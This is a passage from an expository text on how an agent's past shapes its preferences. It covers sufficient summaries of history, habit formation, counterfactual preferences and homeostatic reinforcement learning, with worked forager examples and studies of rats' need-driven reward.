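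- Weak order: at each time, the agent can rank all life paths, and its ranking is transitive.
- Continuity: arbitrarily small changes in past or planned consumption never reverse a strict preference.
- Dynamic consistency: suppose two plans begin with the same consumption, and the agent will find the rest of the first plan at least as good whichever state comes next. Then it finds the first plan at least as good now.
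- Terminal compatibility: in the last period, the agent ranks life paths by the utilities of the complete histories.
- Compensated monotonicity: if two options leave equally good futures in every next state, the agent prefers the one with more consumption now.
- Weak separability: the agent's ranking of risky futures does not depend on how much it consumes now.

Haskell also assumes that for every risky future there is a sure one that the agent likes exactly as much and could get with the same consumption now. Together these conditions imply that the value of a plan after history *h* has the form

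*U*(*h*, plan) = *W*(*h*, *c*, *M*(*h*, next values)),

where *c* is present consumption. The function *M* condenses the uncertain values at the next step into a single number, and *W* combines that number with the value of consuming *c* now. In the familiar case, *M* is the expected value and *W* is the utility of *c* plus γ times *M*. Haskell's framework allows other forms, including an *M* that leans towards the worst case, and both functions can change with the past.

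If the conditions hold, the same formula works with the group in place of the full history. No coarser summary will do, by the minimality proposition. If another summary also supports step-by-step evaluation of the same utilities, every value it can take must correspond to exactly one of Haskell's groups, though several values may correspond to the same group. For example, "energy and number of meals eaten" works for the forager, and dropping the number of meals gives Haskell's summary. If the other summary makes no distinctions beyond Haskell's, the two are the same apart from their labels.

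The forager breaks the fifth axiom. At energy 3, a meal takes it to distance 2 and a rest takes it to distance 1, so if both left equally good futures it would rather eat nothing. Haskell needs the axioms to derive the formula from preferences, but a modeller can instead choose a set of extended states, a starting state, an update rule and the functions *W* and *M*. These always generate a utility function over histories. The forager's utility is defined this way, and the planning results below still apply to it.

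### Planning with the summary

Let *J*(*x*) be the best value the agent can achieve from extended state *x* with a given number of steps left. Haskell's planning recursion is

*J*(*x*) = max over feasible *c* of *W*(*x*, *c*, *M*(*x*, *J* at the next step)).

The planner solves the last step first and works backwards. For a forager that wants to minimise its total distance from the set point, the first two rounds give the following totals.

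| Energy | Lowest total distance, 1 step left | Lowest total distance, 2 steps left | Best action now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | eat |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | eat |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | eat |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | rest |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | rest |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | rest |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | rest |

At energy 2 with two steps left, for instance, a meal takes the forager to energy 4, at distance 1, and from there it can reach distance 0, for a total of 1. A rest takes it to energy 1, at distance 2, and the best total is then 2. The planner needs only the seven numbers in one column to compute the next, however long the forager has been alive.

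Haskell proves that the resulting policy does as well as any policy that uses the full history. The main condition is that histories with the same summary leave the agent with the same feasible actions. Suppose the forager's bush is bare for one step after each meal. The forager can reach energy 2 by eating at 0 or by resting at 3. It wants to eat in both cases, but can't in the first. The planner then has to add "ate at the last step" to the state, although the forager's preferences don't depend on it. The proof also requires the feasible amounts to vary continuously with the state, and covers only finite horizons.

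### Four preferences and the memory they need

Suppose now that the forager can choose among *k* foods. The size of the summary depends on what it cares about.

| What the forager wants | What the extended state must record | Possible values with ten foods |
|---|---|---|
| Energy near 3 | Present energy | 7 |
| A different food from last time | Last food eaten | 10 |
| Foods it has not tried | Set of foods tried so far | 1,024 |
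| Anything at all | The entire history | 10ⁿ after *n* meals |

For a forager that wants to alternate, "berries, roots, roots" and "roots, berries, roots" count as the same, because both end with roots. (Before its first meal it needs one further value, "nothing yet".)

A forager that scores a point for each new food needs to know which foods it has tried, but it can forget their order and how often it ate each one. There are 2^*k* possible sets of *k* foods, or 1,024 for ten foods. No smaller summary works, because if two sets differ, one lacks a food that the other contains, and eating that food next scores a point after one history but not the other. There are still far fewer sets than full histories. After three meals chosen from ten foods, the forager could have tried any of 175 sets of foods, but it could have eaten any of 1,000 sequences.

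The number of values needed can depend greatly on how the modeller describes the actions. If the forager chose only between "something new" and "something familiar", it would need only a count of the foods it had tried, to tell when no new ones were left. That count takes 11 values instead of 1,024.

With no restriction on preferences, the summary may have to be as long as the history itself. For example, a forager might want its afternoon to repeat its morning, step for step. If the morning has five steps, each a meal or a rest, there are 32 possible mornings, and each has a different perfect afternoon. At noon, the forager must therefore remember all five steps. During the afternoon, it can forget each step once it has repeated it correctly.

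Many preferences about the whole course of events need only a little extra memory. For example, if a forager cares about its final energy and how close it came to starving, its extended state needs to record only its present energy and its lowest energy so far. There are at most 28 such pairs, because the lowest level cannot exceed the present one.

Economists use similar running records. In *Duality of Shortfall Aversion* (2026), a consumer's utility depends on present consumption relative to its highest level so far, so the record of past consumption needs to contain only that maximum. In *Time for Memorable Consumption*, Minardi and Savochkin (2019) model people who get utility from remembering what they consumed. Their model allows for the "peak-end rule" from psychology, under which people judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its last one, so two numbers are enough to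 summarize an episode of any length.

### Habits as a summary of past consumption

The most common example in economics is habit formation, in which past consumption raises the level against which people judge their current consumption. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the simplest version, which has two periods and a consumer whose habit in the second equals consumption in the first. First-period consumption therefore affects second-period utility beyond its effect on wealth, so the extended state must include both wealth and first-period consumption, where wealth alone would be enough without the habit.

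Over many periods, a single number called the habit stock can replace the full history of consumption. In one of Haskell's examples, the new stock is α times the old stock plus 1 − α times present consumption, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 1/2 and two consumers each start with a stock of 2. One consumes 0 and then 3, so the stock falls to 1 and then returns to 2. The other consumes 2 in both periods, so the stock stays at 2. If utility depends on consumption minus the stock, the two consumers will rank all future consumption alike.

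This works because the weight on each past period shrinks by the same factor every period, so one multiplication updates all the weights. With other weights, the extended state has to hold more information. Suppose the habit is the average of the last three periods, and one consumer has consumed 1, 2 and 3 while another has consumed 3, 2 and 1. They have the same habit now, but if both then consume 2, the first has a habit of 7/3 and the second 5/3. Haskell's third condition therefore fails, and the extended state has to record all three amounts.

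*Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation* (Rozen, 2010) describes which preferences lead to habits of this form, using axioms about weaning people off their habits by compensating them. A working-paper version covers habits with geometrically shrinking weights, like those above, and distinguishes habits that respond to weaning from habits that persist. To see how the two could differ, suppose one consumer's stock is a unit higher than another's. With Haskell's rule, one extra unit of consumption makes up for the difference now, but it also keeps the stock a full unit higher in the next period, so the compensation never ends. If the new stock were instead half the old one plus a quarter of consumption, the compensation would shrink by a quarter each period.

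*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) applies the same idea to drugs, cigarettes and even work. It summarises past consumption of the addictive good in a stock *S*, which grows with consumption and decays at a constant rate. Utility at each moment depends on the addictive good, other goods and *S*. It is separable over time in those three quantities, but not in the two goods alone. An addict's desires seem to shift from month to month, but the utility function stays the same and only *S* changes. The model represents tolerance by making the same dose of a harmful good less satisfying when *S* is higher.

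A person can both get used to something and get tired of it. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) therefore uses two state variables, a habituation level and a satiation level. The forager's energy resembles the satiation level. If the forager also got used to rich food, its state would need a habituation level too.

An agent can sometimes choose well with less than the full preference summary. In *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization* (2026), the best ratio of consumption to habit depends on the ratio of wealth to habit. Someone with a wealth of 100 and a habit of 10 should consume the same multiple of their habit as someone with a wealth of 50 and a habit of 5. These two people still differ under Haskell's conditions, because a plan to consume 8 would satisfy the second person but disappoint the first.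 But if the plan is expressed in multiples of the habit, the ratio of wealth to habit is enough to choose it.

### What choices reveal about memory

Haskell's second condition involves comparing the same plan after two different pasts, a choice no agent faces. At noon, the forager can choose how to spend its afternoon but can't change its morning. Haskell acknowledges that the theory assumes the agent can make such comparisons, for instance between a plan after a traumatic history and the same plan after an elating one. Without them, there would be no easy way to connect the rankings of plans within different histories.

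This affects how large the smallest summary is. Suppose two foragers start at energy 3. One eats and then rests, so its energy goes to 5 and then 4, with a total distance of 3. The other rests and then eats, so its energy goes to 2 and then 4, with a total distance of 2. Both are now at energy 4, and they rank all future plans, including lotteries, the same way. If a plan's value counts only the distances still to come, their histories fall into one group and energy is a sufficient summary.

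If we also subtract half the distance the forager has already endured from the value of every life path, no choice changes. At any given moment, every plan open to a forager loses the same amount, which is zero at the start. But every plan is now worth half a unit less to the first forager than to the second, so their histories no longer count as the same, and the extended state has to record the total distance so far.

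The minimality proposition is true in both cases, since Haskell states it for a fixed utility scale. The example shows that behaviour does not determine which scale to fix. I think it is natural to use the first scale, since nothing the forager does depends on the running total, but that is the modeller's decision.

Choices are more informative about which histories must stay separate. If an agent ranks plans differently after two histories, no adequate summary can merge them. The forager's choices alone show that it needs all seven energy levels. With two steps left, it has four plans and ranks them differently at each level, except that levels 4 and 5 share a ranking. From best to worst, that ranking is rest twice, rest then eat, eat then rest, and eat twice.

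Lotteries separate the last two levels. Suppose the forager can choose either "rest then eat" for certain or a lottery that gives "rest twice" with probability *p* and "eat then rest" otherwise. At energy 4, the total distance is 2 for the sure plan, 1 for "rest twice" and 5 for "eat then rest", so the forager is indifferent when *p* is 3/4. At energy 5, the sure plan's distance is 4 and the other two are unchanged, so it is indifferent when *p* is 1/4. Choices therefore set a lower limit on the memory an agent needs, though a modeller who cares about comparisons across pasts may want more.

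An observer may be able to tell from an agent's choices that the past matters, but not why. A forager that has found several unripe berries may avoid berries because it now dislikes them or because it expects the next one to be unripe too. Under further conditions, Haskell splits the memory into one part for beliefs and attitudes to risk and another for tastes, but this split is not always possible. In Haskell's example of an anxious person, a running record of past disasters both raises the probability that the person assigns to another disaster and makes life less pleasant, so an observer might be unable to tell which effect explains the person's caution. A similar problem arose with Mr Smith's bets, where probabilities and units of utility appeared only as products.

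### How an outcome came about

People often care about how they got something as well as what they got. The economist Amartya Sen calls the result alone a culmination outcome, and the result together with the process that led to it a comprehensive outcome. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argues that preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing.

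In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted to sit in it if the host insisted, but chooses a less comfortable one when left alone. An onlooker who records only which chair the guest sits in sees the guest enjoy the best chair on one occasion and pass it up on another. No ranking of chairs fits both occasions, for the same reason that no ranking of meals and rests fits the forager.

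A ranking of comprehensive outcomes does fit. For example, we could give the best chair a utility of 2 if the host assigns it and 0 if the guest grabs it, and give the other chair 1. The extended state then needs to record which chair the guest has and who chose it. An agent that cares about process does not always need to record much of the history. Someone who wants to win a game without cheating only has to record whether they have cheated so far, however many moves they have made.

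The guest's reluctance might also depend on how many other chairs were free. A history of states and actions contains this information if the states include the chairs, but a list of the guest's actions doesn't record the chairs that nobody took.

### When people care about what could have happened

Some preferences depend on events that never happen. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, describes an argument with a friend, Barbara. You can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. If you stay, Barbara will either shout at you or lecture you quietly. You have decided to leave, and you want to slam the door only if Barbara would have shouted.

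There are four complete histories: you stay and Barbara shouts, you stay and she doesn't, you leave calmly, and you slam the door. A utility function on these histories gives one fixed number to slamming the door and one to leaving calmly, so your preference between them can't depend on what you believe about Barbara. Perea solves this by adding to each outcome what Barbara would have done if you had stayed, which raises the number of outcomes from four to six. Suppose slamming the door is worth 1 if she would have shouted and −1 if she wouldn't have, and leaving calmly is worth 0 in both cases. Then slamming the door is better if you think the chance she would have shouted is above 1/2.

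If Barbara would have shouted because she was furious, her mood is part of the external state, and a history that includes it already distinguishes the two ways of slamming the door. A theorist can often make the history sufficient by adding the present facts that determine what would have happened.

A coin toss for an indivisible prize also fits this description. Many people think tossing a coin between Ann and Bob is fairer than handing the prize to Ann. Suppose the coin lands heads and Ann wins. If Bob would have won on tails, the procedure seems fair, but if Ann would have won either way, it was a sham. The visible events are the same in both cases, and only the rule for awarding the prize distinguishes them.

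The example is a version of one by the economist Peter Diamond. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) discuss it alongside Allais's paradox, in which many people reverse their preference once a sure $2,400 is no longer on offer. Their explanation is that the desirability of what happens can depend on what could have happened, so winning nothing is worse if you could have had $2,400 for certain.

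Suppose each $100 is worth 1 unit of utility, and winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worth −*r*. The sure $2,400 is worth 24. A lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing is worth 24.09 − 0.01*r*, so the sure option is better if *r* is above 9. The second choice has no sure gain to turn down, so *r* does not apply. A 34% chance of $2,400 is worth 8.16 and a 33% chance of $2,500 is worth 8.25, so the chance of $2,500 is better. These choices seemed to violate independence, but they satisfy it once the outcomes include what the person turned down.

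A history that records the options on offer is enough for this calculation, but not for an agent who cares about how a chance event would have turned out. Suppose you decline a bet on a coin, nobody tosses it, and you mind having declined only if it would have landed heads. Even a complete record of what actually happened leaves out how a fair coin would have landed, and some philosophers would deny that there is any such fact. Stefánsson and Bradley's theory can still represent the preference, because it assigns desirability to combinations of what happens and what would have happened otherwise. It splits "you declined" into two outcomes, one for each way the coin could have landed.

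Perea gives an example in which a player cares only about what actually happens, yet no utility function on complete histories represents that player's preferences. The player's ranking of strategies depends only on the probabilities of those histories, but the game's three players do not fully observe one another's past moves. Perea shows that such a utility function must exist if all players observe every past choice, the player's preferences have some expected utility representation, and no strategy is weakly dominated (never better than another and sometimes worse).

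## How bodily need can determine reward

So far we have set the forager's utility to minus its distance from energy 3 only because this fits its behaviour. The psychologist Clark Hull offered a deeper reason in 1943, when he proposed that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a bodily need. Reinforcement learning usually takes rewards as given. The modeller decides that a food pellet is worth 1, and an algorithm finds the behaviour that collects the most pellets. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) combines the two ideas. In its theory, called homeostatic reinforcement learning, the state of the body determines the reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds the behaviour that collects the most reward.

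### Drive and its reduction

Suppose an animal regulates *N* internal variables *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ, such as energy, hydration and temperature, with set points *h*₁\*, …, *h*ₙ\*. Its drive is

*D* = (Σ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*),

where the sum runs over all the variables, and the exponents *n* and *m* are free parameters. If an outcome changes the internal state from *H* to *H* + *K*, its reward is the fall in drive, *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*). An outcome that raises the drive has a negative reward.

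With *n* = *m* = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. The forager has only one need, so its drive is *d*^(*n*/*m*) and only the ratio of the exponents matters. Here is what a meal is worth to the forager with ratios of 1 and 2.

| Energy before the meal | Reward if *D* = *d* | Reward if *D* = *d*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | −2 | −8 |

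With the squared drive, the same meal is worth twice as much at energy 0 as at energy 1. With the plain distance, it is worth the same at both levels, which seems wrong for an animal close to starvation.

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) require *n* > *m* > 1 and derive four patterns of behaviour for an animal below its set points. Two of these are that larger portions are more rewarding, and that any given portion is more rewarding when the animal is more deprived. In experiments where each successive pellet requires more work, rats keep working longer for larger rewards and when they are hungrier.

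The animal also avoids risk. A forager at energy 0 prefers one unit of energy for certain to a coin toss between two units and none. With the squared drive, the certain unit gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, while the coin toss gives an expected reward of (8 + 0)/2 = 4.

Finally, one need reduces the value of satisfying another. Let *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, and suppose the forager also has a hydration level. At energy 1 with no thirst, a meal reduces the drive from 4 to 0, so the reward is 4. If hydration is also 2 units low, the meal reduces the drive only from √32 ≈ 5.66 to 4, so the reward is about 1.66. Real animals show similar competition between needs, as thirst impairs responses for food and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

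The 2011 paper requires the exponents to satisfy *m* > *n* > 2. With a single need, that would make a meal less rewarding to a hungrier animal, so the 2014 condition is the one to use.

### Learning what reduces the drive

An animal doesn't start out knowing which actions will reduce its drive. In homeostatic reinforcement learning it finds out by trial and error, over extended states. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, and updates it after every step:

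*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions *b* available there, and the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the stored value. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal got (including what it can now expect) and what it had expected.

Suppose the forager starts with all its values at 0, with α = 0.4, γ = 0.9 and *D* = *d*. It eats at energy 1 and gets a reward of 2, so the value of eating at energy 1 rises to 0.8. Later it eats at energy 4 and gets −2, so the value of eating at energy 4 falls to −0.8. If its state were only "food within reach", both meals would update the same value. The second meal would lower it from 0.8 to about −0.03, so the forager would have learned almost nothing about eating.

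Including internal states requires a larger table. Keramati and Gutkin concede that with many needs there are too many combinations of internal and external states to learn in practice.

A stored value also records how good an action was, but not why. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin suggested that an animal with only such values could respond to a sudden change in its needs by multiplying every value by the ratio of the new drive to the old. A rat that learned its habits at a drive of 2 and now has a drive of 3 would pursue all of them 1.5 times as strongly, including pressing a lever for water, even if only its hunger has grown. Other researchers had already proposed that hunger energises habits indiscriminately. Keramati and Gutkin show that the shortcut is exact only if every dimension of the internal state has grown or shrunk by the same factor.

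### From rewards to whole histories

Each reward depends on only two successive drives, but their discounted sum depends on the whole history. Let *D*₀ be the drive at the start and *D*ₜ the drive after step *t*. The sum is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

*D*₁ appears twice, once with weight −1 and once with weight γ, which makes −(1 − γ) altogether. *D*₂ has weight −γ + γ² = −γ(1 − γ), and so on. The sum is therefore

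*D*₀ − (1 − γ) · Σ_{*t*≥1} γ^(*t*−1) · *D*ₜ.

The animal can't change *D*₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so any behaviour that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes the discounted total of drives. The animal therefore has a utility function over histories, but it needs only its current extended state to choose well.

A forager that starts at energy 3, eats once and rests twice always ends at 3 again, but the order of these actions matters. The table uses *D* = *d*.

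| Actions | Energy after each step | Drive after each step | Rewards | Sum, γ = 0.9 | Sum, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat, rest, rest | 5, 4, 3 | 2, 1, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | −0.29 | 0 |
| rest, rest, eat | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 0 | −1, −1, 2 | −0.28 | 0 |
| rest, eat, rest | 2, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.19 | 0 |

For "eat, rest, rest", the formula gives 0 − 0.1 × (2 + 0.9 × 1) = −0.29, which equals the sum of the discounted rewards. "Rest, rest, eat" does slightly better because its larger deviation comes later. "Rest, eat, rest" does best because its deviation never exceeds one unit.

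Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only histories that end at the set point. In other histories, discounted drives and discounted rewards can rank choices differently. For example, if the forager's history ends after two steps, "eat, rest" gives drives of 2 and 1, while "rest, rest" gives drives of 1 and 2. The discounted drives add up to 2.9 and 2.8, so "rest, rest" is better because its total is lower, but the discounted rewards add up to −1.1 and −1.9, which makes "eat, rest" better. The rankings differ because adding up the rewards only to a last step amounts to assuming that the drive stays at its final level for ever.

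The disagreement disappears if the sum is infinite and the drive is bounded above, because the weight on the last drive shrinks to zero as the sum gets longer. The forager example requires the infinite sum because both of the forager's actions move it away from energy 3. If it repeats "rest, eat, rest" forever, its discounted rewards add up to about −0.70.

### Why the future has to count for less

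With γ = 1, the intermediate drives cancel out, and the total reward is the first drive minus the last. A forager that rested until its internal state fell to 0 and then ate its way back to 3 would get the same total as one that stayed close to 3 throughout. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards if seeking reward is to keep them stable.

They compare this to a hill walk from a drop-off point to a pickup point. If you subtract the metres you climb from the metres you descend, every route between the two points has the same total. If early descents count for more than late climbs, the best route goes down at once and stays at the bottom as long as possible.

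In the reviews that eLife published of Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 article, one reviewer called this argument bizarre. The reviewer objected that an animal whose body temperature reaches 45°C cannot return to 37°C, so it needs no discounting to rule out that route, and thought the uncertainty of the future was a much more plausible reason to discount. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew their claim to have the only explanation.

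I think the reviewer was right that the problem comes from the formalism. If the reward at each step were the negative of the drive, rather than the fall in drive, the three orders in the table would score −3, −3 and −2 without discounting. The argument also doesn't determine how steeply an animal should discount. At γ = 0.99, the forager ranks the three orders the same way as at γ = 0.9, though the sums are about a tenth as large.

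The reviewer's point about 45°C also raises the question of how an animal can learn to avoid a state it would not survive. Keramati and Gutkin answered with a simulation in which an agent starts 30 units from its set point, with no prior knowledge, and can move one unit up or down at each step. It moves at random at first, but a long run in one direction is unlikely, and whenever it returns to a state it has visited, it is less likely to repeat a step that took it further from the set point. One agent stayed within 40 units of the set point for a million steps. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 steps each, the average settled at the set point and the largest deviation was 61 units. If 50 units had been fatal, at least one of these agents would have died while learning.

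### Behaviour that the model reproduces

Hull's theory did not easily explain why animals act before they have any need. Mansfield and Cunningham (1980) gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and signalled it with a cue. On the first day the rats' temperature dropped significantly, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

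Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that sees the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing. The ethanol arrives an hour later either way. The warming response keeps the agent closer to its set point over the following day, so the agent learns to choose that response. The agent then overheats when the ethanol is left out.

Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper calculates how large such a response should be. Suppose a cue tells an animal that it will lose 2 degrees at the next step and recover one step later. With *D* = *d*² and γ = 0.9, doing nothing leads to drives of 0 and then 4, for a total reward of −0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 4) = −0.36. If the animal first shivers itself 1 degree too warm, the drives are 1 and 1, and the total is −0.19. Keramati and Gutkin show that the best response is half the expected drop if γ is close to 1. The benefit of shivering early depends on the drive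 function being curved. With *D* = *d*, doing nothing would give −0.18 and shivering −0.19, so the animal should not warm itself in advance.

Another old objection to Hull was that food delivered straight into the stomach often isn't rewarding, even though it reduces the need. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley to drink milk, but not to have it pumped into their stomachs. McFarland (1969) trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water, then switched the green key off and introduced a yellow one. For one group the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals pecked it more and more, then less and less as they filled up. For the other group it delivered the same amount of water to the stomach, and these animals never took to pecking it.

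The 2014 paper accounts for this by separating what the animal senses from what its body receives. The animal estimates a drink's effect on its body from the taste, and the reward is the fall in drive that this estimate implies. The internal state changes according to the drink's actual effect. Water delivered straight to the stomach isn't tasted, so it earns no reward, but it still quenches thirst. In McFarland's experiments, too, when animals stopped depended only on the total amount of water they received, however it was delivered. Saccharin is the opposite case, because it tastes like a source of energy but supplies none.

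Taste may not be the only signal animals learn from. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of work on the theory, highlights a 2022 experiment by Grove and colleagues in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. This suggests that later effects on the body can correct the estimate based on taste.

Before accepting the 2014 paper, eLife's editors asked how the theory could be true when people overeat and take drugs. Keramati and Gutkin added a simulation in which very tasty food earns a bonus *T* on top of the reward for reducing drive. With a squared drive and a meal of size *K*, the bonus raises the reward as much as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*) would. For the forager, whose meals supply 2 units, a bonus of 4 would make every meal as rewarding as if its set point were 4. The simulated agents ate beyond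 their real set point. The theory doesn't predict the bonus, which Keramati and Gutkin added because experiments on the brain's reward system suggest that palatable food can override satiety.

A reviewer also suspected that the simulations fit only because the parameters could be tuned, and doubted that the theory could be falsified. Keramati and Gutkin responded with five predictions. In one, rats press a lever for food, and the amount each press yields suddenly drops from 1 gram to 0.125 grams. The theory predicts a short burst of pressing before the rate settles. Models in which an animal acts only when it falls below its set point predict a direct switch from a slow steady rate to a fast one.

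Another prediction is that an animal facing one event that reduces its drive and one that increases it should want the reduction first. A forager at energy 4 that rests and then eats passes through 3 on its way to 5 and scores −0.8 at γ = 0.9. If it eats first, it passes through 6 and scores −1.1.

The equivalence between seeking reward and staying stable follows from defining reward as a fall in drive, as another reviewer pointed out, so it is not a finding about animals. The empirical claim is that brains compute something like this reward, and the 2014 paper limits that claim to needs the body regulates. It leaves out the rewards of company and novelty, and parents who sacrifice themselves for their young. The paper also assumes that set points never move and that the animal reads its internal state without error. The paper suggests that relaxing these assumptions could help explain drug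 tolerance and anorexia. For an artificial agent, someone also has to choose the set points.

### Bodies that change by themselves

In the original model, the internal state changes only when the animal receives an outcome, so an animal that reached its set point could stay there by doing nothing. Real bodies use energy all the time, as the forager's does when it rests. The model also discounts rewards by the number of actions instead of by time, so a reward one action away has the same weight whether the action takes a second or an hour.

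Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, deal with both problems by letting time run continuously and the body drift. The reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. They prove that the total discounted reward equals

*D*(now) + ln γ × *J*,

where *J* is the discounted drive added up over the rest of the agent's life. Since ln γ is negative when γ is below 1, the agent again maximises reward by minimising discounted deviation. The result closely matches the one for separate steps. At γ = 0.9, *J* has a weight of about −0.105, and the corresponding sum in the step-by-step formula has a weight of −0.1.

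They tested the idea on a simulated agent in a flat, closed world with resources at fixed places. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep, and it tired both from moving and from staying awake. It was given its drive function but had to learn how its body and the world would respond to its actions. After training, it predicted less future deviation in places close to whichever resource it lacked, so its predictions depended on both its location and its needs. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) reported a simpler version with two resources, in which the agent also learned to regulate itself.

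Internal variables can also affect one another, so the most direct route to the set point may not be the best. Yoshida and colleagues give fever as an example. An infection disturbs the immune system, and a higher temperature helps to restore it. The body moves away from its best temperature for a while, but the total deviation over time is smaller. The 2014 paper described discounting as a reason to take the shortest path to the set point, which is true only if the body can take that path.

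The review also relates drive reduction to reward shaping, a method of adding rewards that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. A little algebra shows the connection. We can split the reward *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁ into two parts:

(*D*ₜ − γ*D*ₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)*D*ₜ₊₁.

The bracketed term at the front is a shaping reward. It gives the animal quick feedback, but its discounted sum over an endless history is always *D*₀, so it gives the animal no reason to prefer one history to another. All the animal's preferences come from the remaining term, a small penalty for the drive after each step. At γ = 1 this penalty is zero, which is another way to see why the theory needs discounting.

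Yoshida and colleagues report that researchers have since used the theory to model cocaine addiction and to control real robots. Others have suggested that people's financial goals work like set points. The reviewers' worry about falsifiability seems more serious for money than for salt or water, because a psychologist who can choose the set point after seeing the behaviour can make the theory fit many different behaviours.

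### A cue that rats had learned to avoid

In all these models, value depends on internal state, but an animal could arrive at that value in different ways. It might have to learn separately what each thing is worth in each internal state, or it might remember what a cue leads to and work out the value from its present needs. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to put an animal into a state it has never been in before.

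In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 laboratory rats to associate levers with tastes. Laboratory rats normally never run short of sodium. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage, accompanied by a sound, the rats received a squirt of 9% salt solution in the mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, with some pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

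After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of sodium deficiency. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable. Several days later, when the rats had recovered their sodium balance, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

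A table of values learned by trial and error cannot produce this result, because it would contain a negative value for "salt lever, normal sodium" and no value for "salt lever, low sodium". The drive account can produce it if the rat remembers that the lever predicts salt. At normal sodium levels, more sodium would push the rat past its set point, so the expected reward is negative. When sodium is low, the same expected salt reduces the drive, so the expected reward is positive. Keramati and Gutkin had already argued in 2011 that animals can estimate the value of some outcomes directly in this way, even in a state they have never experienced.

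Robinson and Berridge prefer a different model, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). It takes the value the animal has learned for a cue and adds log κ, where κ represents the brain's present state. In the state where the learning took place, κ is 1, so log κ is 0. If the learned value is −2 and low sodium raises log κ to 3, the cue's value immediately becomes 1.

The salt experiment doesn't distinguish between the two models. A single κ for all cues would have made the sugar lever more attractive too, so κ has to be specific to salt, and the rat again needs to know which outcome each lever predicts. Keramati and Gutkin argue that anticipation favours their theory. When a rat sees the cue for ethanol, its temperature is still normal, so its present state gives it no reason to start warming itself.

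The result is clearer for cues than for deliberate actions. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments, rats short of sodium did not repeat an action that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt again while deficient. In others, rats did press more on a lever that had been paired with salt. The prior training on the sugar lever may also have contributed to the result by teaching the rats that levers can be attractive. Salt may also be a special case, since an animal that could learn the value of sodium only after running short of it might die before it learned.

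Nobody has yet fully traced how the brain does this. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and low sodium together raised a marker of neural activity far more than low sodium alone, especially in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Many researchers think that dopamine carries the prediction error in this system. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the response of dopamine neurons to salt depends on an animal's sodium balance, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the animals' appetite for salt. The dopamine signal may therefore follow bodily need without causing the animal to seek salt.

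### Illness and the value of spending

People's internal states can also change how much external goods are worth to them, and it is not always obvious whether the value will rise or fall. Illness might make money more valuable because it pays for help, or less valuable because a sick person can't enjoy spending it on a holiday.

As Mr Smith's case showed, bets alone cannot separate how likely people think a state is from how much they would value money in it. In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013) used older Americans' reports of their own well-being as a stand-in for utility. They estimate that with a one standard deviation increase in the number of chronic diseases, the marginal utility of consumption (the value of a little extra spending) is 10% to 25% lower than for the same person with no chronic disease. An earlier version of the paper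 gave a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 17%, so the direction of the effect looks more certain than its size.

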